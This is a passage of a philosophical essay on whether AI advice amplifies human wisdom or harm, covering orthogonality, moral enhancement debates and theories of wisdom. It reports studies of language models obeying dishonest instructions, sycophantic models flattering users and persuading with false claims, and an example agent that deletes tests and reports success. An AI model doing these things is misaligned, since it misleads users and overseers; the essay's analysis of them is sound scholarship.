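If the adviser improves until 90 per cent of its suggestions are good, the discerning owner gains 6.24 units and the undiscerning one gains 1.44, although she chooses as poorly as before. She breaks even when three-quarters of the suggestions are good. The weaker performers' losses in Kenya therefore don't show that they would lose with a better adviser than GPT-4. Better advice helps the undiscerning owner, but in this example she stays 4.8 units behind the discerning one.

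An owner who cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones would do even better by adopting every suggestion from an adviser that good. To do this safely, she has to know that the adviser is good. If recognising good judgment requires it, the people who most need help are the least able to choose a good adviser.

An owner who can't assess an adviser's suggestions beforehand may still be able to see whether they worked, and so judge the adviser by its record. An adviser with an even chance of being right each time will be right on at least nine of ten suggestions only about 1 per cent of the time, so even a short record can be enough to identify such an adviser. Johnson and colleagues point out that young children already keep track of a source's accuracy and conflicts of interest. Judging by record works well for a shopkeeper who tries a new price and counts the week's takings, but badly for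 the minister, whose trials take three seasons each.

Advisers can also give reasons, and recognizing a good reason is often easier than thinking of it. A minister who would never have wondered what eats mosquito larvae can see at once why the question matters when her agents raise it. She may also remember to ask something similar about her next project, in which case the advice has improved her judgment as well as the decision. But she has to read the argument and be able to follow it, and many of the people solving law-school problems just pasted in the question and took the answer.

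A third method is to get a second opinion, for example by asking another AI system to criticize the first one's plan. The AI reviewers in the research experiment found real faults. A second opinion is less useful when both systems have learned the same mistake. When the systems disagree, the principal has to decide which one to believe. The research agents leaned towards the kindest reviewer, and a minister in a hurry might do the same.

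Each of these methods takes some judgment, and sceptics can add that relying on AI may erode it. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that handing thinking over to AI can hinder people from learning skills and weaken the skills they already have, though it says the risk depends on how people use AI. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether wise AI would weaken human wisdom or improve it in practice.

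People can gain from advisers wiser than themselves, and the sceptics' argument goes too far if it denies this. For example, people who can't diagnose an illness often choose a good doctor. Recognising good judgment usually takes less judgment than exercising it, so AI advice can improve a principal's decisions if she has enough judgment to check the AI's record or follow its argument. The advice is least likely to help with rare decisions whose results take years to appear, because she can't check the AI's record on them and has to rely on the argument alone.

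She also has to act on the advice, which the minister who sprayed before the rains failed to do. That minister might have done better to sign an order at the start, while she was calm, to halt the spraying automatically if the second mosquito exceeded a certain share of the catch. She would then have needed good judgment only once, when it was easier to exercise.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that designers could build some of this caution into AI, as a bias against any action that might be harmful under one of several competing standards. The minister would then benefit from her agents' judgment even if she didn't recognise it. But children would keep catching malaria while the agents held back, and somebody would have to notice when waiting had become more dangerous than acting.

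## The goodness of ends

An automatic order to halt the spraying does not protect the villagers if the programme's purpose is to drive them out. The minister who wants their land already tests before she scales up and monitors her traps carefully. To protect the villagers, somebody would have to change what she wants or stop her from getting it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reasoning can change what people want, other than by showing them how to get something else they want.

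### Hume, Bostrom and the moral realist

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He meant that a belief never moves anyone to act unless it serves some desire they have, and that no desire is irrational in itself. For example, he said it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

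Hume allowed that reasoning changes many desires indirectly. A minister who wants the spraying because she thinks it will save children will stop wanting it if she learns that it will bring a worse disease. The minister who wants the villagers' land would stop wanting it if she learned that the river was about to flood it, but she would still want to enrich her family and might look for other land to take. In Hume's view, learning a fact can change only the desires that depend on it, and some desires don't depend on any facts.

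Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies the risks of advanced AI, put forward the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. "More or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple mind can't pursue a goal too complicated for it to represent, and an intelligent agent whose goal was to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long.

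Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory of motivation. Even if some moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, he argues, an agent could have other desires strong enough to outweigh them. The thesis is also only about what is possible. It would still be true if clever people were usually kind, so it can't establish the amplification argument's second premise, which is about actual principals. It implies only that better reasoning doesn't guarantee better aims.

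Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants, may object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover that starving the villagers is wrong, and so would not want to do it. Besides moral realism, this objection assumes that the agent's kind of intelligence can discover moral truths, that recognising such a truth gives the agent a motive, and that this motive is stronger than its others. A realist can consistently believe that the minister knows she is doing wrong and doesn't care.

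The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Monday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and many people agree, but the man could still be very good at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. A realist may reply that real intelligence includes seeing what is worth wanting. The orthogonality thesis would be false in that sense of intelligence, but people worried about the minister could make the same point about her skill at planning.

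### Cleverer people and better people

Philosophers argued about this question in relation to drugs and genes before AI made it pressing. In 2008, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that *cognitive enhancement*, such as taking drugs that improve memory, makes catastrophe more likely unless *moral enhancement* goes with it. By moral enhancement they meant strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice, by biological means if necessary.

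Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes Persson and Savulescu's five-step argument. They argue that doing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows small groups and even individuals to harm millions. In a large population, a few people will want to cause such harm. Moral enhancement on the scale needed to prevent it isn't likely soon. Until then, scientific progress is therefore "in one respect for the worse".

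The argument gets much of its force from the number of people who have the means to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that one person in a million would release a plague if they could. If a thousand people know how, the chance that at least one of them would do it is about 0.1 per cent. If a million people know how, it is 63 per cent. Curing nine-tenths of the would-be killers would reduce that to 9.5 per cent, which is still far higher than when only a thousand people knew how. (This assumes that ability and malice are unrelated. Amodei thinks the people who have the ability now seldom have the motive.)

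Harris denies that harming is easier than helping. Persson and Savulescu had pointed to a gunman who killed 32 people in minutes at Virginia Tech in 2007, and claimed that people can almost never save that many lives as quickly. Harris replies that in 2009 a passenger saved perhaps 290 people by overpowering a man who was trying to blow up their plane, and that smallpox vaccines have saved enormous numbers of people.

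Persson and Savulescu (2011) respond in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that the passenger could save those lives only because a bomber happened to be on his flight, whereas a driver can plough into a crowd on almost any day. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards in place to stay up but falls if someone removes one. A state with enough nuclear weapons could end all worthwhile life on Earth, but no single act could guarantee that such life continues.

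This is a good argument that harm requires fewer favourable conditions. It doesn't show that harm will be more common, because many more people want to save lives than to end them, and laws and security measures restrain many of those who want to kill. Persson and Savulescu mention these restraints themselves.

Harris also argues that moral improvement is largely cognitive. He says racism, for instance, usually involves false beliefs about other groups, and he credits education, public disapproval and law with greatly reducing it. Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps but doubt that it is enough. They think xenophobia often persists unexpressed and can break out when resources run short, and they cite the violence in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Harris also says that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should, and more knowledge is unlikely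 to help someone who already knows what to do. Persson and Savulescu add in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (2017) that neither therapy nor reasoning has made psychopaths care more about others.

However, a stronger motive is an improvement only if its aim is good. In *Moral Blindness*, a reply to a later paper by Persson and Savulescu, Harris (2016) distinguishes making people more moral from making them more motivated to be moral. Persson and Savulescu now accept that moral enhancement needs reasoning too. Their example of the hormone oxytocin shows why. It can increase trust and generosity, but in experiments it also made people more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own to save a group.

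Harris also points out that a catastrophe may result from incompetence rather than malice. He quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have "global village idiots". Persson and Savulescu agree, and say they claimed only that moral enhancement is necessary. Harris's point is not an objection to the amplification argument, which covers errors as well as bad aims.

### Whether to slow science down

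Persson and Savulescu's argument seems to imply that we should slow science until people are morally better. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objects that biological moral enhancement would itself require a great deal of science, and probably cognitive enhancement to speed that science up. Halting research to avoid a catastrophe would therefore also halt work on the proposed remedy. Gordon and Ragonese make a similar objection in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*.

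Fenton also thinks Persson and Savulescu undervalue the benefits of science. They compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of winning something, and they considered the winnings small because life is already good. Fenton replies that life is not good for people who face disease or crop failure, and that stopping research could also threaten human survival, for example by leaving climate change unsolved. Harris adds that people will die every day of causes that faster science might have prevented.

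Persson and Savulescu reply to Harris that they never recommended waiting. They had called progress worse in only one respect, and they say they can't coherently oppose the research that moral enhancement depends on. They ask why people can't have both faster research and moral enhancement, with some of that research going into making people better. *The current debate* (2012) says that Fenton's objection about the need for science had gone unanswered, which seems a little harsh, because this reply largely concedes it.

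With this concession, the argument supports directing research towards moral enhancement rather than slowing research down. Persson and Savulescu admit that moral enhancement may take too long to arrive. A policy of having both faster science and moral enhancement therefore still depends on timing, because the danger grows if science produces weapons before it produces the remedy.

### Can the two aims come apart?

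Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, question whether anyone can pursue cognitive enhancement without also pursuing moral enhancement. They think cognitive enhancement aims at a mind that flourishes as a whole, which takes more than knowledge. They give the examples of Derek, who has memorised vast quantities of sports statistics but can't make sensible everyday decisions, and Matilda, who accepts a columnist's long list of good advice for living without asking why any of it is true. They say Derek lacks practical wisdom and Matilda lacks theoretical wisdom, or deep understanding.

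Carter and Gordon argue that wisdom is also a moral good. Most writers on the subject think wisdom and wickedness are incompatible, although Dennis Whitcomb, whose survey Carter and Gordon rely on here, disagrees. If most writers are right, making someone wiser makes them morally better. Carter and Gordon also note that many philosophers think emotions consist of judgments or involve them. Gratitude, for example, may include the judgment that someone has done you a favour. If so, they argue, making people more grateful or compassionate partly means improving how they think.

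The argument is persuasive about what complete cognitive flourishing would include. But a drug that improved a plague-maker's memory would make him more dangerous without bringing him anywhere near complete flourishing. Carter and Gordon share the worry about purely intellectual advances, and they don't claim that cognitive enhancement is enough to make people moral. They would rather stop sorting enhancements into two kinds and ask which trait each one improves, how it will lead people to treat each other, and whether it makes destructive technology more dangerous.

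Persson and Savulescu's later work suggests a reply to them. People use reasoning to work out whom they should care about and what justice requires, while moral enhancement strengthens their motivation to act on what they conclude. The two are distinct even if a good person needs both.

The separation therefore holds in only one direction. Knowledge and planning skill can grow without any improvement in aims, as with the malevolent minister, who used a better forecast to more than triple the expected harm. It is harder to improve someone's ends without improving their understanding, since a person who cares more but misjudges whom she is affecting may do more damage, as the oxytocin experiments suggest. The amplification argument needs only the claim that knowledge and planning skill can grow without better aims.

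### What people would want if they knew more

Knowledge might improve a person's ends even if it doesn't guarantee good ones. *Full-information theories* say that what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. In an influential 1986 version, the philosopher Peter Railton imagined an ideal adviser, a version of the person who has full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. On his account, the person's good is what this adviser would want her to want in her actual situation.

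In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and homesick and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest in his condition. A fully informed Lonnie, acting as his adviser, would want him to want clear fluids instead. Railton asks what the adviser would want *for Lonnie* because the two are in different positions. For example, Lonnie may have a very good reason to look for a doctor even though an adviser who knows everything has none.

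This is a theory of what is good for one person, so it doesn't by itself yield good ends in the sense used here. A fully informed version of the greedy minister might advise her to take the land more quietly. Railton treated morality separately, as a matter of what would be rational if the interests of everyone affected counted equally. But the minister already knows exactly what will happen to the villagers, so her refusal to count their interests equally doesn't come from a lack of information.

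In 1995 Connie Rosati raised a different objection, which applies even to one person's good. To compare the lives a person could lead, the adviser has to know what each would be like from the inside, and that depends on the character and past experience of whoever is living it. Suppose a villager wonders whether to leave the river for the town. An adviser who has lived in the town can't experience the river as someone who has never left it does. If she forgets the town in order to do so, she can no longer compare the two. There may be no point of view from which anyone could appreciate both lives. Even if an adviser could absorb all this experience, it might change her so much that the villager would have no reason to care what she preferred.

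Rosati's objection is strong against the idea of *full* information, but people can still gain from learning particular facts. Lonnie is better off knowing that he is dehydrated, whether or not anyone could know every life he might lead. An AI adviser could often provide help like this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed something similar as a goal for a very powerful AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together", but only where people's wishes would then agree. Knowing more and thinking faster are instrumental capabilities, and would mainly make the greedy minister better at taking land. Being more the person she wished she were would help only if part of her wished to be less greedy.

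The requirement of agreement protects the villagers more, because their wishes would conflict with hers no matter how much everybody knew. But this protection comes from giving the villagers a say, which they could have without anyone becoming better informed. Rosati's problem also recurs on a larger scale, because people today may not recognise themselves in the humanity that the AI extrapolates, or see why they should defer to it.

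### Asking a machine to cheat

These theories concern what ideal people would want. Experiments with actual people show that AI can worsen their conduct, perhaps without changing what they want. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants report die rolls and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Some participants reported the numbers themselves. Others had a machine do it and instructed it by writing explicit rules, choosing the data it learned from, or setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

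About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. When they could set a general goal for a machine, and so get it to cheat without telling it exactly what to do, more than 84 per cent cheated. The rise can't be due only to dishonest people choosing to use a machine, because it also occurred when participants had no choice about delegating.

The participants probably wanted the extra money in every version of the task. Reporting a false number means telling a lie, while turning a dial towards profit lets a person benefit from a lie and still feel fairly honest. If so, the machine removed a restraint on their pursuit of money without changing their aims.

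Köbis and colleagues also had people give written instructions to language models and to human agents. They found that the models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions, though the requests were not always more dishonest when the agent was a machine. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't end it. Newer models may refuse more often. Still, anyone with a large, wicked plan used to need many human helpers, some of whom might refuse. If the greedy minister had relied on human crews to poison the fish, a few of them might have gone home or warned the villagers.

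### Advice that takes the user's side

AI can also affect people's intentions without anyone asking it to. A *sycophantic* model agrees with its users and praises them more than they deserve. Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more than people did. They also ran two pre-registered experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one less inclined to agree.

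People who talked to the sycophantic model came away more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict. An exploratory analysis suggests a possible reason: the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Yet participants rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

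The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, and some may later have apologised anyway. They may also have cared about the other person as much as ever, but come to believe that person was at fault. Either way, the other person was less likely to get an apology.

We need a standard to judge whether such a change makes people better or worse. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* proposes one that most moral theories could accept. An intervention counts as moral enhancement if it makes someone more likely to consider another person's welfare in some situation, without making them less likely to do so in other situations or towards anyone else. By this test, oxytocin fails if it increases concern for one group while reducing it for another, and sycophantic advice fails more clearly.

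A model that reminded people of the other side of the quarrel might pass. But the participants preferred the model that didn't remind them, so a developer that trains its models to please users may end up with the wrong kind, which leaves the other side out.

### Changing minds about policy and charity

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied AI that tries to change people's minds. Its four pre-registered experiments included 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

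The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had done about eight hours of paid preparation. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

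AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since received extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, but accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well. People were hardly any more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of its claims were false.

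Someone who changes her mind about a policy may have the same aims as before but new beliefs about how to achieve them. Hume allowed that reasoning can affect desire indirectly in this way. The new beliefs make her choice better if they are true, but in these experiments false claims were just as persuasive as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

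The effect didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. AI's influence on policy opinions also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

Giving more to children in need looks like a moral improvement, and it passes the minimal test if donors don't give less to others as a result. But what donors cared about may not have changed. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, and such facts could persuade someone who already cared about children. If people had come to care more, some of the effect might have remained months later, although one ten-minute conversation is a weak test of that.

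The researchers also chose the cause. The same system, working for the greedy minister, could tell the villagers that the river was no longer safe and that they should sell their land cheaply. To improve people's aims, whoever directs the persuasion has to know a better aim from a worse one and want the better one, and skill at persuading doesn't provide that knowledge or that desire. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that build these systems may gain power, since they can decide which positions their models argue for.

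AI agents could also try to persuade the minister herself. Their arguments might work if she has been ignoring some concern she has for the villagers. But she gives the agents their instructions, so she can tell them to stop arguing, or replace them with a system that agrees with her.

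## Whether wisdom is one faculty or several

The minister who wanted the villagers' land ran her programme carefully. Philosophers disagree about whether someone like her has any wisdom, and the answer affects the amplification argument's second premise. If wisdom is a single thing that includes good aims, AI cannot make her wise while she still wants the land. If wisdom covers several abilities, AI could improve some of them without improving the rest.

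### Cleverness with a good aim

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal a person has set, good or bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good goal. A clever bad man can therefore deliberate correctly and get exactly what he wanted, which in Aristotle's view will be a great evil for him.

Aristotle argues that nobody can be practically wise without being good. People reason about what to do from a premise about what is best, and he thinks only a good person sees the right premise, because wickedness deceives us about "the starting-points of action". The greedy minister starts from the belief that her family's wealth comes first, so even if all her later steps are sound, she reaches the wrong conclusion.

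Aristotle thinks nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom. Children and animals may be brave by nature, but without reason such qualities do harm, and he compares them to a strong body that falls badly because it can't see. This is close to the amplification argument, since a stronger body falls harder. He also thinks every full virtue needs practical wisdom, and practical wisdom needs good character, so a person who fully has one virtue has them all.

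If he is right, AI could make the greedy minister much cleverer, but it couldn't fully amplify her practical judgment without also improving her aims.

Part of this is a dispute about words. The villagers starve whether we call her skill at running trials "cleverness" or "judgment". But practical judgment, as defined earlier, includes seeing which question matters. If that means the question that matters for her own aims, she sees it very well, because she checks that the insecticide kills fish. But Aristotle means the question that really matters, and she misses that one because she never asks whether she should take the land. Other parts of practical judgment, such as knowing how far to trust an estimate, don't depend on which meaning we choose.

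Aristotle considers an objection that applies well to AI advisers. People who want to be healthy obey a doctor without learning medicine, so someone without practical wisdom could perhaps obey a person who has it. He answers that a person who does just acts only because the law demands them is not yet just. This is a good point about character, but the amplification argument is about harm. The villagers would be equally safe under a minister who followed wise advice for poor reasons, although the greedy minister has no reason to follow it.

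Even in Aristotle's account, a person can have some of these abilities without others. He separates practical wisdom, which "issues commands", from *understanding*, which only judges whether what someone else says about practical matters is sound. The minister who believed her agents' report and then sprayed anyway had understanding without practical wisdom. Aristotle also says that thinkers such as Thales had great theoretical wisdom but didn't know what was good for them.

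### Too many jobs for one trait

Later followers of Aristotle have given practical wisdom many functions. The philosopher Christian Miller counts seven, including setting ends, finding means to them, noticing what a situation calls for and settling conflicts between virtues. An honest doctor, for example, has to notice that a patient has misunderstood the diagnosis, find a way to explain it, and decide how much to say if the truth will frighten the patient. Miller sees little reason to think one trait performs all these functions.

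*Flirting with Skepticism about Practical Wisdom* (2021) raises two further concerns. One is that the list of functions assigned to practical wisdom may be arbitrary. The other is that if practical wisdom performs all of them, honesty and courage may have no content of their own. The paper ends by taking seriously the possibility that practical wisdom doesn't exist as a trait, in which case the name is just a convenient label for a collection of abilities.

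Mario De Caro, Maria Silvia Vaccarezza and their colleagues reply by keeping practical wisdom and giving up the separate virtues. They think a good person has a single ethical expertise, and that "courage" is our name for it when there is danger. This expertise depends on four capacities: perceiving what is morally at stake, deliberating about it, regulating one's emotions and being motivated to act. They compare it to the expertise of a wine critic, who needs a trained nose and palate but whose judgment of a wine is more than a list of smells and tastes. They also point out that cognition includes memory, attention, reasoning and much else, and nobody concludes from this that it doesn't exist.

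That is a fair defence of the concept, but it settles little about whether the parts of wisdom can be separated. The comparison with cognition shows this, because a person can lose much of her memory and still reason well. Kristján Kristjánsson and Blaine Fowers, who also defend the concept, compare practical wisdom to the decathlon, which is more than ten unconnected sports, but a decathlete can improve her javelin throw without running any faster.

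Both sides therefore accept that wisdom involves several capacities, but disagree about whether these together form something further. De Caro and colleagues allow that a person can be wise in some areas of life and not in others. They also say that someone could get the highest possible score on all four capacities and still act unwisely through weakness of will. On their view, better deliberation alone would not make the greedy minister wise, but she could still learn to deliberate better.

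### Three things a wise person knows

Grimm (2014), in *Wisdom*, divides wisdom into three kinds of knowledge and argues that each is necessary: knowing what is good or important for well-being, knowing where one stands in relation to it, and knowing a strategy for getting there. In his example, Smith knows that a loving marriage matters but believes he already has one, although his selfishness has been wearing it away for years. Smith has the first kind of knowledge without the second, so he does nothing to repair the marriage.

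The minister's agents could help her most easily with the second and third kinds, since they can count malaria cases, survey the rivers and draft plans. It is harder to know how much a fishing people's way of life is worth, for the reasons discussed earlier that make the problem intractable.

Another philosopher, Sharon Ryan, thinks that well-justified beliefs are enough for wisdom, even if they are false. She counts Ptolemy's error about the solar system as bad luck that shouldn't disqualify him. Her disagreement with Grimm affects what AI can be said to amplify. Suppose a minister surveys her rivers as well as anyone could and still misses the fish. Ryan could call her wise but unlucky, while Grimm could say that she didn't know where her districts stood. An AI system that told her about the fish would save them whichever view is right, but it would clearly make her wiser only on Grimm's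 view.

Grimm leaves open whose well-being a wise person has to know about. If it is only her own, and wealth contributes to it, the greedy minister might qualify as wise. If it is everybody's, the minister might still know that the villagers' lives matter and not care. Grimm is unsure whether someone could have all three kinds of knowledge and fail to act on them.

He also observes that we speak of a wise gardener or a wise stock analyst but not of someone being wise at mathematics. He thinks "wise" fits only where no formula settles what is important or how to achieve it. That would explain a survey he cites, in which North Americans named people they thought intelligent and people they thought wise. Those named as intelligent included Albert Einstein and Bill Gates, those named as wise were almost all moral and spiritual leaders, and only Oprah Winfrey was on both lists. People evidently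 use the two words differently, but the survey doesn't show that those left off the second list were unwise.

### How psychologists define wisdom

Psychologists who study wisdom disagree about whether it includes good aims. Johnson and colleagues summarise five theories and two consensus models meant to capture what such theories have in common.

| Theory | What it counts as wisdom | Does it include moral aims? |
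|---|---|---|
| Balance theory | Using knowledge and skill for the common good, guided by ethical values; balancing different interests, and the short term against the long | Yes |
| Berlin wisdom model | Knowledge of life and of how to handle its problems; allowing for context, differing values and uncertainty | No |
| MORE life experience model | Coping with uncertainty; openness; reflection; managing emotions | No |
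| Three-dimensional model | Curiosity about life; questioning one's beliefs; sympathy and compassion | Partly |
| Wise reasoning model | Knowing the limits of one's knowledge; seeking and combining viewpoints; flexibility | No |
| Common wisdom model (consensus) | Moral grounding together with sound metacognition | Yes |
| Integrative model (consensus) | Care for others, calm emotions and open-mindedness, which help people use their knowledge and metacognition | Partly |

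The greedy minister could do well under the wise reasoning model but would fail under balance theory. Both consensus models include some concern for others, but agreeing to put compassion and humility in one definition doesn't show that the two occur together in people. A single total score can also hide a lack of one of them, since someone who scores 9 for humility and 1 for compassion gets the same total as someone who scores 5 for each.

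In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024) studied how ordinary people recognise wisdom. Participants imagined ten people, including themselves, facing a difficult choice with no clear answer. They compared these people in pairs, such as a scientist and a teacher, on how likely they were to show 19 characteristics, including thinking logically and caring for others' feelings. Then they rated how wise each person was.

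The 19 characteristics formed two groups. *Reflective orientation* includes thinking before acting, thinking logically and controlling one's emotions. *Socio-emotional awareness* includes caring for others' feelings and recognising that one might be wrong. Much the same two groups appeared in all eight cultural regions studied. People rated highly on one were usually rated highly on the other, with a correlation of 0.69. Some of this correlation may reflect a halo effect, in which participants who thought well of someone rated them highly on everything.

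Participants gave the highest wisdom ratings to people who seemed both reflective and socially and emotionally aware. But among people who seemed only moderately reflective or less, participants rated those who seemed more socially and emotionally aware as less wise. The teacher, for instance, seemed about as reflective as the scientist and more attentive to others, yet participants rated the scientist wiser. Participants also rated themselves above most of the other nine people for socio-emotional awareness and below most of them for reflection.

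These ratings measure how wise people seem, which may differ from how wise they are. A minister who hid her motives could be rated high on both dimensions, and a skilled swindler pays close attention to other people's feelings. The ratings also came from convenience samples, which may not represent their countries.

### What a correlation can show

Psychologists can compare people's scores on wisdom tests with their scores on intelligence tests. The correlation shows how closely the scores are related among the people tested, but not whether either trait can increase without the other. For example, height and weight are correlated, but adults can gain weight without getting taller.

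Even if intelligence and wisdom are fairly strongly correlated, many people can have one and lack the other. The table shows how many people in the more intelligent half would be in the less wise half if both sets of scores followed a bell curve.

| Correlation | Share in the less wise half |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.69 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 14% |

A low correlation between wisdom and intelligence doesn't prove that they are independent. Wisdom might require a minimum of intelligence that everyone in the sample already has, and unreliable tests make any correlation look weaker than it is. The correlation also depends on what the wisdom test rewards, and will probably be stronger if the test rewards factual knowledge than if it rewards compassion.

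Researchers can find out whether AI help raises one quality without the other only by providing the help and measuring both. The law-school experiment did this for one small part of wisdom, self-knowledge, which did not improve even though AI raised people's scores. A correlation among people also may not hold for machines. A person's knowledge and judgment may grow together because the same years of experience build both, but a developer can train a model on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime without giving it that experience.

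### Stored answers

Some writers have tried to define wisdom for machines as well as people. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* describes the best of 90 entries. The largest prize went to Rudolf Laine, who connects much of wisdom with *amortised optimisation*, which means applying an answer that past experience or computation has already produced, whereas direct optimisation means searching through the alternatives on the spot. For example, the river people might follow a rule against draining pools at a certain time of year long after everyone has forgotten the reason.

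Laine thinks stored answers matter more when the world changes slowly. Suppose it took a thousand hours of trial and error to find the river people's rule. If the rule stays good for 10,000 decisions, that works out to six minutes of searching per decision. If the river changes after a hundred decisions, it works out to ten hours per decision, and working out each answer from scratch may take less time. Laine expects AI to speed up change and so make stored answers relatively less important, though probably never irrelevant.

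His account fits Aristotle's observation that young people can be excellent mathematicians but don't seem to have practical wisdom, which takes long experience of particular cases. But David Manley, a philosopher who helped judge the competition, objects that following inherited practice is only sometimes wise. A sensible arrow-maker copies an old design because she knows that generations of use have improved it, but people also copy superstitions, and some ideas survive because they spread easily, whether or not they help anyone. Manley also doesn't think GPT-1, an early language model, was wise, though it was a product of amortised optimisation.

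Laine accepts that a stored answer isn't necessarily wise. People also need to know when to rely on it. Thane Ruthenis, who won the second-largest prize, defines wisdom as roughly this ability, which resembles the metacognitive strategies of Johnson and colleagues. A person can know many rules without having much sense of when they apply, or the reverse. Neither kind of knowledge requires good aims. A family of poisoners, for example, can pass down effective recipes and know when to use them.

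Chris Leong, another prize-winner, compares ways of training an AI system to be wise, including having it imitate people its developers consider wise. The findings of Rudnev and colleagues suggest that developers might choose people who seem thoughtful and pay too little attention to whether those people care about others.

### Questioning the goal

*Architectural Wisdom* draws its main division between intelligence, which is pursuing a goal, and wisdom, which is deciding whether to pursue it. On this definition, before a wise system acts, it has to settle how far ahead to count consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses nobody could undo. In one of the paper's examples, an agent carries out an instruction to clean up a code repository by deleting the tests, then reports success without considering what the tests were for.

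*Architectural Wisdom* defends this division against the *intelligence-completeness thesis*, which holds that wisdom is just what a sufficiently intelligent system does. Supporters of that thesis can point out that an agent pursuing nearly any goal does better if it plans far ahead, considers the people it affects and avoids irreversible losses. The paper replies that a system built to make as many paperclips as possible would not ask whether paperclips are worth making, however intelligent it was. It also appeals to the orthogonality thesis, and notes that language models still flatter their users and invent facts after three years of large gains in capability.

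The paperclip example and the orthogonality thesis are about goals, so they don't show that intelligence fails to bring foresight or caution, which are a large part of what people mean by wisdom. The greedy minister may plan decades ahead and carefully avoid any loss her own family couldn't recover from. The evidence about language models is weaker still. Flattery has persisted for three years, but that may be because developers train models on users' approval, and later models may not have the fault.

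The paper also argues that wisdom can work without continuous thought, as when Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. This still takes good judgment beforehand, as does an automatic order to halt the spraying.

*Architectural Wisdom* admits that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom isn't sharp, and leaves experimental tests to later work. It relies on legitimate human governance to decide what is morally acceptable. If the greedy minister controls that governance, the system will consider whose interests to count and then accept her answer.

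### Three tests

We can compare these accounts by asking whether an agent can have some parts of wisdom without the others, whether someone could train each part separately, and whether any part requires good ends.

| Account | Can the parts come apart? | Could someone train them separately? | Does any part presuppose good ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Cleverness can exist without practical wisdom, but not the reverse | Cleverness, yes; practical wisdom only along with good character | Yes, practical wisdom |
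| Miller's sceptical view | Yes | Probably | Setting ends well does |
| De Caro and colleagues | The four capacities can, to some extent | Probably, to some extent | Yes, moral motivation |
| Grimm | Yes, as with Smith | Facts and strategies, yes; knowledge of what is good is harder | It takes knowledge of what is good, but perhaps not the wish to pursue it |
| Psychological theories | Probably, since even high correlations leave exceptions | Correlations can't tell us | In some theories |
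| Laine | Yes, stored answers and the skill of using them | Probably | No |
| *Architectural Wisdom* | Yes | Yes, according to the paper, but untested | It relies on good governance |

The evidence best supports the view that "wisdom" refers to several abilities that help one another, and that many people also take the word to require good aims. There is good evidence that an agent can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another. The agents in the six-day research projects were good engineers but poor judges of their own papers. AI also seems better at forecasting ordinary events than at predicting the effects of an action.

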